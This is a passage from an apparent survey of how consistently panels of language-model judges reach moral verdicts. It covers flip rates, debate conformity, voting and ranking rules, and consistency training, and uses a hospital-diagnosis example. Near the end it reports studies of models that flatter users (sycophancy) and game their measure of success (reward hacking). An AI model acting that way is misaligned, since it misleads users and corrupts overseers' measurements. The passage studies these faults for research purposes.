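The evidence on flips is more encouraging than the evidence on errors. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied models that use a written safety policy to label an AI agent's recorded actions safe or unsafe. They reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that its meaning had not changed. After subtracting the rate at which each model's verdicts changed on identical prompts, the rewordings flipped between 1.1% and 7.6% of verdicts among four small models. A much larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no extra flips.

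The judges mostly flipped on different items. Weng and colleagues measured the overlap between two judges as the number of items on which both flipped, divided by the number on which at least one did. The overlap was below 0.20 for every pair of judges and below 0.05 for two pairs.

Even when two judges' flips have an overlap of only 0.20, a panel can flip as often as a single judge. If two judges each flip on 10% of items, they flip together on 1% of items when they are independent, which is an overlap of about 0.05. At an overlap of 0.20, they flip together on 3.3%. Consider a panel of three such judges who agree on the original case and decide by majority, with every pair overlapping by 0.20. The panel flips 3.3% of the time if every joint flip involves all three judges, and 10% of the time if each involves only two. At an overlap of 0.05, the range is about 1% to 3%. Weng and colleagues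 did not combine the judges' votes, so their results don't show whether a panel would remove most flips or only a few.

Judges can tend to make the same errors and still flip on different cases, because an error is a verdict that differs from the right answer, while a flip is a change in one judge's verdict between two versions of a case. Suppose three judges assess ten cases, and all get the first two wrong and the rest right. After a small edit to each case, the first judge flips on case 3, the second on case 5 and the third on case 8. No two judges flip on the same case, so the majority verdict stays the same in all ten, including the two it gets wrong.

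A plausible explanation is that a judge's score combines an assessment of the case, which other models share because their training is similar, with an effect of the wording that is largely specific to that model. Voting cancels much of the wording effect but keeps the shared assessment, so a panel can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

Outvoting only works when the edit affects the judges differently. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details to the policy, such as version numbers and notes from a review committee, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts flipped, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of that shift would probably remain in a panel's verdicts. Retelling a story may be worse than changing a few words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that for 37.9% of their dilemmas, the verdict withstood trivial edits but flipped when the story was retold from another point of view.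 Outvoting offers no protection if a retelling changes every model's interpretation of the situation.

It is useful for judges to change their verdicts together when the change in the case is relevant. Weng and colleagues also replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which flipped 32% to 71% of verdicts, depending on the judge. All but one of the flips were from unsafe to safe, as they should be under a more lenient policy. A majority vote would preserve most of that shift.

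### Finding the judge that decides

A developer can find out which judge a verdict depends on by leaving each one out in turn. Shaik, Gomes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* with three models that voted on whether chatbots' answers about office documents contained particular claims. With three judges, the omitted judge's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree.

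| Judge left out | The other two disagree | This judge is outvoted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22.0% | about 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.0% | about 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | about 12.5% |

The last column can be calculated from the middle one. In a two-to-one vote, both members of the majority are pivotal, so the middle column counts every divided vote twice. Half that column's total is about 23.5%, which is the share of votes that were divided. Subtracting a judge's middle-column figure from this share gives the share of all votes in which that judge dissented.

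Shaik and colleagues conclude that each judge supplies a meaningful number of deciding votes. That is true, but the panel's verdict matched GPT-5.4's more than 98% of the time. Gemini was the strictest judge and Claude the most lenient, which made GPT-5.4 the median voter. If each judge flipped 10% of the time, the opening calculation would give a panel that divides this often a flip rate of 6.2%. But Gemini and Claude are likely to disagree on the claims that are close calls for GPT-5.4, and when they disagree, a flip by GPT-5.4 changes the panel's verdict. Testing GPT-5.4 alone would therefore reveal most of what there is to know about this panel's consistency.

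The paper also treats the majority verdict as stable because the chatbots' total scores hardly changed when the panel graded the same answers three times. But totals can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, because a claim that goes from pass to fail cancels one that goes from fail to pass.

When component scores are added together, testing the judge by removing one component at a time can miss a component that matters. In the hospital assistant's first example, telling the patient now beat delay by 19 points to 18. Without the rules component, delay would win by 13 to 10, so the verdict depends on that component. Without the outcomes component, telling would still win, by 15 to 11. But that component also matters, because two more points from it for delay were enough to reverse the verdict for the second patient. The developer therefore has to remove each component and also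 vary its scores.

### When the models read each other's answers

Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran debates between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found that the form of the discussion affected which model changed its verdict. When two models answered simultaneously and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates.

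When the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 became the most compliant of the three. It and Claude agreed within the first round in nearly 90% of debates when Claude spoke first, but in only about 40% when GPT-4.1 did. They had agreed 66% of the time when neither could see the other's first answer, so seeing GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude less likely to give the same one.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate a judge's preference for its own earlier verdict from conformity to other speakers. Each speaker who had already chosen a verdict in the round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of choosing it by 9.2. The factor was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03 for Claude. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise have chosen a verdict 20% of the time, it would choose it about 70% of the time after one such speaker and 95% after two.

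When all three models took turns, nearly every debate ended in agreement, but the speaking order still affected what they agreed on. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, the group sided with the narrator in over 70% of the quarrels. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

The opening calculation no longer holds when the models conform. If the second and third speakers always copy the first, the panel flips whenever the first speaker does, which is 10% of the time. This is worse than the 2.8% in cases where the three would have agreed anyway and better than the 17.2% in contested cases, but the verdict in contested cases now depends on which model speaks first.

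The debate format changed Gemini's verdicts even before the models exchanged answers. Gemini sided with the narrator in about 27% of cases when asked alone, but in about 51% in the first round of a simultaneous debate, when its instructions described a debate but it had read nothing from its partner. Its verdicts in the two settings matched only 53% to 54% of the time, compared with 85% to 87% for GPT-4.1. A developer who tests a model alone may therefore learn little about how it will vote in a panel.

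The models also changed their verdicts more often when the researchers told them to value consensus as much as correctness. In the paper's table, failures to agree fell for two of the three pairs of models, from 17.4% to 7.3% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, although the paper states that consensus did not increase.

The researchers ran each debate once. They used models that do not reason before answering, and newer models have since replaced them. Chance could explain a changed verdict in a single quarrel, but not a gap between 90% and 40% across 1,000 quarrels.

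### The same verdict from different voters

A panel can also reach the same verdict while its members change sides. In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) built ADEPT, a system in which one language model, OpenAI's o3, plays several characters with different ethical views. The characters make opening statements, reply to each other and then vote by secret ballot. In Zohny's test, a health service had 32 ventilators for 58 patients, and a panel of six had to choose one of four policies.

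The first panel voted four to two to rank patients by prognosis and settle ties for the last ventilator with a weighted lottery. Zohny then replaced its Catholic bioethicist and care ethicist with a deontologist and a legal arbiter. The second panel chose the same policy, again by four to two. But three of the four characters who sat on both panels had changed their votes. The nurse and the consequentialist moved to the winning policy, and the virtue ethicist left it. (The paper's abstract says that four changed, but its voting tables show three.)

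The consequentialist's reasons are worrying because its estimates differed between two panels that had the same facts about the ventilators and the patients. On the first panel, it estimated that moving ventilators away from patients who were not recovering would save six to nine more people than fixed allocation. On the second, it estimated that avoiding such withdrawals would reduce the number of survivors by less than 2%, or about one person at most.

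Zohny ran each debate only once, with some randomness in the model's answers, so the new members may not have caused the changes. Repeating the debate with the original six characters might have produced some of the same changes. Still, someone who recorded only the winning policy and the margin would have concluded that the system was perfectly consistent. The hospital assistant's developer should record who voted for what, because a combined verdict that has lost most of its original supporters may be overturned by the next small change.

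### Criteria that vote in circles

Actual cycles are easier to find in panels whose members are measurements. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, used published results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated criteria such as accuracy, speed and brevity as voters and the language models as the options. In formal logic, for example:

| Criterion | Best | Second | Worst |
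|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4, each on two of three criteria. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

That figure makes cycles look more common than they are. For each subject, the researchers searched every set of three criteria from a list of six and every set of three models with complete data, roughly 30,000 combinations, and counted the subject if any one of them produced a cycle. In a separate test that did not search for cycles, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of cases, compared with 66.6% for random rankings of the same sizes. With three models and three criteria, it failed to give a consistent ranking in 1.7% of cases, below the 5.6% expected by chance.

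Combining three slightly different measures of accuracy always gave a consistent ranking, while combining one measure of accuracy with speed and brevity did so in only 80.8% of cases. These criteria are not moral ones, but a panel of rival moral theories is more like the second group, so its rankings will probably be inconsistent in some cases too.

The study also shows how sensitive a combined ranking can be when the criteria are reliable. For cycle-free rankings by accuracy, speed and brevity, Gordienko and colleagues asked whether any change of up to 5% in the models' running times could alter the result. No such change could alter the winner in 92.4% of the rankings, or the complete order in 80.9%. Averaging each model's ranks avoids cycles but, like the Borda count, allows an added model to change the order of the others. In 44 of the 57 subjects, adding one model reversed the order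 of at least two of the original 15. In world history, the added model was less accurate than all of them, but adding it moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have given a panel of value models near-identical moral cases and counted how often its combined verdict changed. Wu and colleagues have a suitable panel of five value models, but they scored its answers by similarity to reference texts. Their system also repeats its combining step up to six times, depending on the question, so it could combine the models differently for two near-identical questions.

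Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's data could provide a first answer without new model runs. One could take the majority verdict of any three of their four models and count how often an edit changes it. However, those were general-purpose models with no assigned moral theories.

A proper test could use the hospital assistant's three components. Each would score all the options and name one, for every case and every edited version. The edits should include reworded text, options in reverse order, an added irrelevant fact such as the weekday, and some changes that ought to alter the verdict. People sympathetic to each theory would have to check the edits, since the theories differ on what is irrelevant. For the panel and for each component, the researchers would also measure how often the verdict changes when an unedited case is repeated, and subtract that from the rate of change on edited cases.

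Researchers should sort cases into unanimous and divided ones using separate runs from those that test the edit. Otherwise, a single two-to-one vote may be a fluke, and a return to unanimity would look like an effect of the edit. If the flip rates in the opening calculation are about right, roughly 180 unanimous cases and 350 divided ones would give an 80% chance of detecting each difference between the panel and a single judge.

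If the researchers saved every score, they could apply a vote, an average and a weighted sum to the same answers. Debate would need separate runs in all six speaking orders. To see how much the models' flips coincide, the researchers could compare the panel's flip rate with the rate expected if the models flipped independently.

The most important comparison is between a panel of three and a single component asked three times. Both take about the same amount of computation, and both average out random variation. If the single component's majority verdict is as consistent as the panel's, the panel's consistency comes from repetition, not from combining different moral theories.

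## Removing cycles by fitting one scale

When a panel's votes form a cycle, a developer can force them into a ranking by fitting a single score to each option, because scores cannot form a cycle. Companies fit scores this way when they train reward models on people's comparisons of chatbot answers.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. In the version that Newman (2022) presents in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, each option has a positive strength, and the strengths determine how often one option beats another:

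P(i over j) = strength of i ÷ (strength of i + strength of j)

An option's score is the logarithm of its strength. To fit the model, a developer looks for the strengths that make the observed comparisons most probable. Zermelo's procedure starts with any positive strengths, such as 1 for every option, and updates them repeatedly:

new strength = total wins ÷ sum, over all rivals, of (comparisons with that rival ÷ (own strength + rival's strength))

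In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Across all pairs, X wins seven comparisons, Z six and Y two. If every strength starts at 1, the new strength of X is 7 ÷ (5/2 + 5/2) = 1.4, and the same calculation gives 1.2 for Z and 0.4 for Y. After more rounds, the strengths settle at about 1.85 for X, 1.37 for Z and 0.40 for Y, when scaled so that their product is 1.

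The fitted model therefore ranks X first and predicts that X beats Z 58% of the time, although three of the five people prefer Z to X. The same three prefer Z to Y, so there was no majority cycle to remove. X ranks first because it beat Y 5–0, while Z beat Y only 3–2. If Y were not on the list, Z would rank first, even though everyone ranks Y below X.

This is another form of the Borda count's sensitivity to added options. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each option has its own free score and the data cover every pair, the fitted scores put the options in exactly the Borda order. That order favours broadly acceptable options over options that a narrow majority likes best, which some designers of a moral judge might want.

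A real reward model has less freedom because it computes every score from the text with one set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that this restriction can make a model violate even weak Pareto. If the score is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, the best-fitting model may score one response above another that everyone prefers to it, because the same weights also have to fit all the other comparisons.

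A unique best fit exists only if a chain of wins leads from every option to every other. An option that wins every comparison would get an infinite score. Newman prevents this by adding a mild prior assumption about the strengths. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley--Terry model* (2026) confirms that when these chains of wins exist, Zermelo's procedure reaches the best fit from any positive starting point, though it can be slow. Newman's alternative update is over a hundred times faster in some cases.

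### What happens to the cycle

When options form a cycle, each one leads to every other by a chain of wins, so the model always has a best fit. Take the three components that produced the Condorcet cycle, with T (tell now) beating D (delay), D beating C (conceal) and C beating T, each by two votes to one. Every option wins three of its six comparisons. Starting from strengths of 1, the update for each option is

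3 ÷ (3/2 + 3/2) = 1

Nothing changes, so this is the best fit. All three options have the same score, and the model predicts that each beats each of the others half the time.

Fitting one scale removes the cycle, but it also discards all the information in the votes. Three components that voted by tossing coins would, on average, produce the same scores. A developer who saw only the scores could not distinguish a panel with no view from one in which, for every option, two thirds of the votes oppose ranking it best.

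Very small differences can then decide the verdict. Suppose the developer asks each component each question 100 times, which gives 900 answers and 300 wins for each option. If one answer about T and D changes in favour of T, T has 301 wins, C has 300 and D has 299, so the assistant tells the patient. If one answer changes the other way, D comes first and the patient waits. In a reward model, a longer description or a warmer phrase could have the same effect.

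Training a language model on the scores can magnify such a gap. In the standard method, a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one, and a setting β controls how strongly training favours high scores. At the optimum, a gap between two answers multiplies the odds of the better-scored one by e^(β × gap). If β is 100, a gap of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about seven.

### Keeping the cycle and drawing lots

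A developer can model the preference between each pair of options instead of scoring each option separately. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which gives each pair a score that changes sign when the two options swap places. These scores can represent a cycle, but the developer still needs a way to choose among the options.

One answer comes from game theory. In a two-player game, each player names an option without seeing the other's choice, and a randomly drawn component picks the winner. A player who always names T loses two thirds of the time to an opponent who names C. A player who names each option a third of the time wins half the games, whatever the opponent does. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) explains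 that an equilibrium exists for any set of pairwise preferences.

An assistant that plays this equilibrium tells a third of such patients the result now, delays telling another third, and conceals it from the rest, so identical cases get different verdicts by design. The hospital could make one draw per patient and record it so that running the program again would not change the answer, but the assistant would still often treat two identical patients differently.

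For a cycle of three with unequal majorities, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two:

chance of T : chance of D : chance of C = (D's margin over C) : (C's margin over T) : (T's margin over D)

Nash learning from human feedback applies the idea to language models by training a model to produce answers that people prefer to those of an opponent, often a version of itself. Liu and colleagues compare this with reward-based training as the penalty for departing from the original model approaches zero. They prove that no scores can match a cycle and that, leaving ties aside, the Nash solution is a single response if and only if one response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise it is a mix of at least three responses. In either case, a fully optimised reward-trained model tends to give only its top-scoring response, which in the example of X, Y and Z is not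 the majority's choice.

They consider the spreading fairer because a model that always gives one answer suppresses minority views, especially when the question asks for an opinion and not a fact. They expect Nash training to preserve several views without any extra mechanism, since a majority winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows. They acknowledge that in practice people rank only a few responses and training stops early, so reward-trained models collapse only partly.

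The argument is reasonable for a chatbot that many people ask about politics, but weaker as a general defence of minorities. If 51% of a panel ranks telling first and 49% ranks concealment first, the Nash solution is to tell every time, so the 49% never get their first choice. An option can be excluded even when it is part of a cycle. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses in a cycle where the fourth beats the first by two to one, yet the solution chooses each of the first three a third of the time and never chooses the fourth. In the hospital, variety also doesn't help the individual patient, who gets only one of the three treatments.

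Randomising can also be defended on welfare grounds. Suppose people usually, but not always, choose the option that benefits them more, and the developer sees only their choices. Halpern and colleagues review a comparison of the highest average benefit a rule could have achieved with the average benefit it does achieve. When people's choices track their benefits closely, the worst-case ratio of the first to the second is at least about twice as high for choosing the top option on a fitted scale as for the Nash solution. No rule that is given one comparison per person has a better worst case than the Nash solution. This argument applies when the aim is to satisfy a population, but it does not extend to moral theories, because they do not benefit from a verdict.

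Randomising does not remove abrupt changes between near-identical cases either. Suppose T beats D and D beats C by two to one, while C beats T by only 50.1% to 49.9%. The assistant then tells the patient about half the time. If a slight rewording makes T beat C by the same margin, T beats both alternatives and the assistant always tells the patient. The patient's chance of hearing the diagnosis roughly doubles, which violates the requirement in *Fairness Through Awareness* that similar people face similar probabilities.

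### Reversing the weakest majority

A developer who wants a definite order can instead choose one that overrules the majority preferences as little as possible. Kemeny's rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, does this by giving each possible order one point for every vote that agrees with it on a pair, and picking the order with the most points. Counting votes, not just overruled majorities, can separate the three orders that each overrule one majority in a cycle of three.

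Suppose a panel has 100 judges. T beats D by 70 to 30, D beats C by 56 to 44, and C beats T by 55 to 45. The order T, D, C agrees with 70 votes on the first pair, 56 on the second and 45 on the third, which makes 171. Now suppose two judges who had T above C change their minds:

| Order | Points before | Points after |
|---|---|---|
| T, D, C | 171 | 169 |
| C, T, D | 169 | 171 |
| T, C, D | 159 | 157 |
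| D, C, T | 141 | 143 |
| D, T, C | 131 | 129 |
| C, D, T | 129 | 131 |

Before the change, the majority for C over T is the weakest of the three, so Kemeny's rule overrules it and the assistant tells the patient. After the change, that majority has 57 votes and the majority for D over C has only 56. The rule now overrules the majority for D over C instead, which moves concealment from last place to first.

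This sensitivity is hard to avoid. When the three majorities are equal, three orders tie, and the slightest change in the votes selects one of them. Kemeny's rule has the advantage of always putting a majority winner first, so it would choose Z in the earlier example. Peyton Young showed that if a correct order exists and every judge has the same better-than-even chance of getting each pair right, Kemeny's order is the most likely to be correct. Neither assumption is safe for rival moral theories. The rule is also slow to compute for many options, since ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders.

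The three methods disagree about these 100 judges:

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scale | T, C, D | T, C, D |
| Kemeny's rule | T, D, C | C, T, D |
| Nash solution | T 19%, D 16%, C 65% | T 18%, D 21%, C 61% |

The scale is steadiest here because T wins far more comparisons overall than C, but it ranks C above D against a majority of 56. The Nash solution moves only slightly, but under it most patients would have the result concealed from them. C has a large share because T beats D so heavily that T does well against any mixture containing much D, and C is the option that beats T. A clinician would struggle to explain to a family that the result stayed hidden because the panel strongly preferred telling to delay.

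### Votes or probabilities

A developer must also choose whether to fit the scale to soft or hard comparisons. A language model may output a probability of 0.9 or 0.6 for preferring T to D. The developer can keep these probabilities (soft comparisons) or record both as a win for T (hard comparisons). If a judge's probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, both fits give the same ranking. If they do not, the soft fit has to reconcile conflicting probabilities, while the hard fit uses only which option won each comparison.

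Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compared the two fits using eight small open models as judges. The models compared news summaries and replies in a conversation, and the researchers averaged each comparison over both presentation orders. They then measured how well each fitted ranking correlated with human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. On both tasks, six of the eight individual judges did better overall with hard comparisons. When the researchers pooled all eight, the soft fit did better:

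| Judge and fit | Summaries | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B alone, hard | 0.500 | 0.637 |
| Gemma-2-9B alone, soft | 0.504 | 0.594 |
| All eight, hard | 0.473 | 0.573 |
| All eight, soft | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| All eight, soft, weighted by reliability | 0.505 | 0.599 |

Qian and colleagues suggest that pooling averages out individual inconsistencies, so the size of the probabilities becomes informative again. The soft fit to a panel is equivalent to averaging the judges' probabilities and fitting a scale to the average. The exception supports their explanation. The judges were especially inconsistent about how engaging a reply was, and on that question the hard fit did slightly better even for the whole panel.

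Their measure of inconsistency, the cycle rate, averages 0.44 on that question. This is above the possible maximum, since with six replies at most 8 of the 20 triples, or 40%, can be cyclic. Their formula can count a triple twice if a judge prefers whichever reply comes first, so the figure probably includes position bias as well as true cycles.

The weighted fit in the last row estimates a reliability parameter for each judge from the comparisons alone. Judges with fewer cycles got more weight. The weighting helped, but on the replies Gemma-2-9B alone still beat every fit to the full panel. The panel still has some use, because a developer without human ratings would not know which judge to trust.

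The weighting would be risky on a moral panel. Qian and colleagues concede that it can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct one. It also gives less weight to a judge whose probabilities stay close to one half. A care component that gives such probabilities because there are caring reasons for both options would lose influence to a rules component whose probabilities are always near zero or one, regardless of which is right.

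### Two descriptions of one option

All of these methods take the list of options as given, and the scale they produce can depend on how often the same option is listed. In the even cycle, suppose someone lists concealment twice in slightly different words, and the components are indifferent between the two versions. D beats both versions of C, so it now wins more comparisons than any other option and comes first. Listing delay twice would put T first, and listing telling twice would put C first, so whoever writes the list can choose the winner even if the components' judgments stay the same.

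*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard fit has this weakness. The paper requires that a near-copy of an option get nearly the same score as the original, and that adding the copy hardly change the other scores. Its remedy is to give less weight to options that closely resemble others, much as MacAskill and colleagues did by adding option sizes to the Borda rule. If the two versions of concealment each get half the weight, the three-way tie returns. In a test on answers to a single prompt, extra near-copies affected the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one.

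The Nash solution handles exact copies of an option without any weights, because the copies share the original's chance of being chosen. A near-copy can still change the solution. If a new wording of "tell her now" narrowly beats the old one and also beats everything the old one beat, it can take over the old wording's whole chance, although the patient still hears the same news.

The weighted fit needs a measure of similarity, such as the distance between numerical representations of two texts. "Tell her before the weekend" and "Do not tell her before the weekend" may be close on such a measure, and two sentences that recommend the same act may be far apart. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee holds only for the measure the designer picks.

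A reward model also has to score wordings that nobody compared during training. Suppose it gives "tell the patient today" 4.1, "wait until Monday" 4.0 and "inform the patient before she goes home" 3.8. Scores on a single scale cannot form a cycle. But the first and last wordings describe the same act, so telling the patient beats waiting in one wording and loses to it in the other. A single scale does not guarantee equal scores for equivalent descriptions, so a developer has to train for that separately, for instance with paired cases.

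## Training models to judge equivalent cases alike

Ordinary training grades each answer by itself, so it cannot register that a model gave two patients with the same facts different advice. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose grading the answers to related prompts together. One way to do this is to add a second term to whatever the training already maximises:

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ

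Here φ is 0 when the answers stand in the required relation and −1 when they do not, and λ sets the weight of φ. The required relation is "same verdict" for two wordings of one case, and can be "opposite verdict" for two cases that differ in a decisive fact.

Consistency training has to keep the ordinary objective, because an assistant that always recommended concealment would satisfy every "same verdict" requirement. Pres and colleagues therefore suggest either training for consistency and usefulness together or training for consistency afterwards, with a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point.

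### Penalising different scores for the same case

The most direct method penalises a model for scoring two descriptions of the same thing differently. For a reward model that learns from human ratings, the loss to minimise has this form:

loss = (score − human rating)² + α × (score − score of the paraphrase)²

Suppose the model scores "tell the patient today" 4.1 and "inform the patient before she goes home" 3.8. If α is 1, the second term adds 0.09 to the loss, so training moves the two scores closer together.

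Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike and compared it with a standard one. Both had to pick the better of two chatbot answers, first in the original wording and then after changes such as paraphrases, typing errors and added quotation marks. The figures are percentages of correct choices:

| Type of question | Original: standard | Original: penalised | Altered: standard | Altered: penalised |
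|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalised model lost less accuracy than the standard one on all four types of question when the wording changed. But it was also 1.7 to 5.7 points less accurate on the original wording. On the safety questions, which are the closest to moral judgment, it was less accurate than the standard model on both wordings. The gap between the two wordings narrowed from 9.2 points to 5.8 only because accuracy fell further on the original wording than on the altered one.

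Although training used only paraphrases, the penalty hardly changed the drop they caused on the difficult chat questions (6.6 points before, 6.4 after), but it cut the average drop from the other alterations from 17.1 points to 8.9. Wu and colleagues say this shows that the robustness generalises. It could also mean that the model became less responsive to all wording, including wording that matters, which would help explain the lost accuracy. When they used the two reward models to improve a chatbot's answers, though, the model trained with the penalty led to the better answer in up to 59% of comparisons.

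Models can be trained to judge equivalent cases alike without losing accuracy. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) covers models that score how well a robot's recorded movements carry out a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five further paraphrases of the instruction made them only partly steadier and required several queries per score. Penalizing variance between paraphrases during training made the scores steadier and more accurate, with no extra queries afterwards.

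### Copying the answer to the clean question

Another method uses the model's own answers as the target. The developer asks a question without any misleading cue, records the answer, and trains the model to give the same answer when the cue is present:

loss = −log P(answer to the clean question | question with the cue)

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) give a simple pair of prompts in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. In the clean prompt, the user asks what 2 + 2 is, with 4 and 5 as options. In the other, the user first says that a maths expert usually picks the option that is 5. For the hospital assistant, the added cue could be a clinician's remark that "personally, I'd say nothing".

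Irpan and colleagues also tested a version that works inside the network. It minimises the squared distance between the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading, on the part of the text that both prompts share at the end. They measured how often five models resisted a user's wrong suggestion on exam questions:

| Model | Before training | Trained on its own answers | Trained on its own activations |
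|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

Training each model on its own answers changed its accuracy on the same questions, asked without a suggestion, by less than two points. But when Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of its own, its accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it resisted wrong suggestions less often than before training.

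It is less clear which part of the model to train. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four training targets on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, and averaged the results over five models. The best target was the model's attention patterns, which govern how much it draws on each earlier word, on one test and its activations on another.

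All these versions assume that the model answers the clean question well. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested what happens when it does not. They gave open models one of several faults and then applied seven consistency methods, in about 600 runs. In models that had learned to confirm a user's answer to an arithmetic problem even when it was wrong, only 25% of runs reduced the fault. 63% of runs reduced reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.

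Training on clean answers raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 points on average, but the direction varied enough between runs that this could be due to chance. Training on activations raised it by 18.8 points, with increases in 18 of 20 runs. Irpan and colleagues found the opposite, which Africa and Mani attribute to how the models already answered clean questions. Irpan's models usually answered them without flattery, so training made them flatter less, whereas the models with the implanted fault often flattered the user even on clean questions, so training made them flatter more. Earlier training also mattered, as the consistency methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but left it almost unchanged in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

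A developer can check the clean answers to exam questions against a key, but moral cases usually have no key. If the hospital assistant conceals too many diagnoses when nobody nudges it, this training will teach it to conceal them just as often when a clinician objects.

### A tournament that counts order flips as ties

A developer can also change how a judge's comparisons become rewards, so that a preference that depends on presentation order does not affect the reward. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet did this while training a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, to argue about moral dilemmas. They hoped that learning to argue better would also make the model a better judge.

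A larger model extracted 185 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. A logic program then kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. The 4B model argued each dilemma under five frameworks: Kantian ethics, utilitarianism, virtue ethics, care ethics and social contract theory. It wrote eight arguments for each of the resulting 780 prompts, then compared every pair in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt.

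Suppose one argument defends a man who stole bread for a starving child and another condemns him. If the model prefers whichever argument it reads first, its preference reverses with the order, and the pair counts as a tie. The Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties, so the researchers used an extension of it:

P(i beats j) = strength of i ÷ (strength of i + ν × strength of j)

The parameter ν is greater than 1, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. If two arguments are equally strong and ν is 2, each wins a third of the time and they tie the remaining third. An argument's reward is its fitted score minus a penalty for being longer than the others, and training favours arguments whose reward exceeds the average of the other seven.

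This rule prevents an argument from getting a higher reward because of its position. It does not reward the model for judging consistently, because the reward goes to the arguments and a flipped verdict only makes the comparison uninformative.

The researchers tested the trained model on cases from outside the tournament. They also tested the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, which were either chosen for the task or picked at random:

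| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order flips, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Order flips, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 4.4% |
| Siding with the narrator | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

Training more than halved order flips on the ambiguous cases. The model also recognised ambiguity slightly more often, so it did not reduce flips by overlooking moral conflict. It gave much more direct advice. But it sided with the narrator about as often as before, accepted the user's framing more often, and became 3.1 points less accurate at choosing a fable's moral from five options.

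The figures for how often the model accepted a framing may be unreliable because the model scored its own replies. A larger model that had not taken part in the training scored the same replies and judged that 54.3% accepted the framing before training and 58.6% after. Acceptance rose under both scorers, but the rates differed.

Four chosen examples produced fewer order flips than the whole training run, and they also reduced siding with the narrator. But the researchers chose one set of examples for the dilemmas and another for the advice posts, so the two improvements came from different sets. With the chosen examples, the model also called 32 of 587 clear cases irresolvable, compared with 5 without examples, and its acceptance of the user's framing rose to 29.0%. With random examples, it called 103 of the clear cases irresolvable and accepted the framing in four out of five posts. Some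 of the reduction in flips may not reflect more consistent judgment, since a model that declines to decide in both orders has not flipped.

The trained model also became less consistent at judging arguments written by people. On 15,000 pairs of these arguments, the rate at which its preference flipped with their order rose from 29.9% to 38.5%, and explicit ties rose from 3.6% to 8.8%. On the pairs it decided consistently both before and after training, its agreement with human raters stayed at about 82%, so its judgment of argument quality did not deteriorate.

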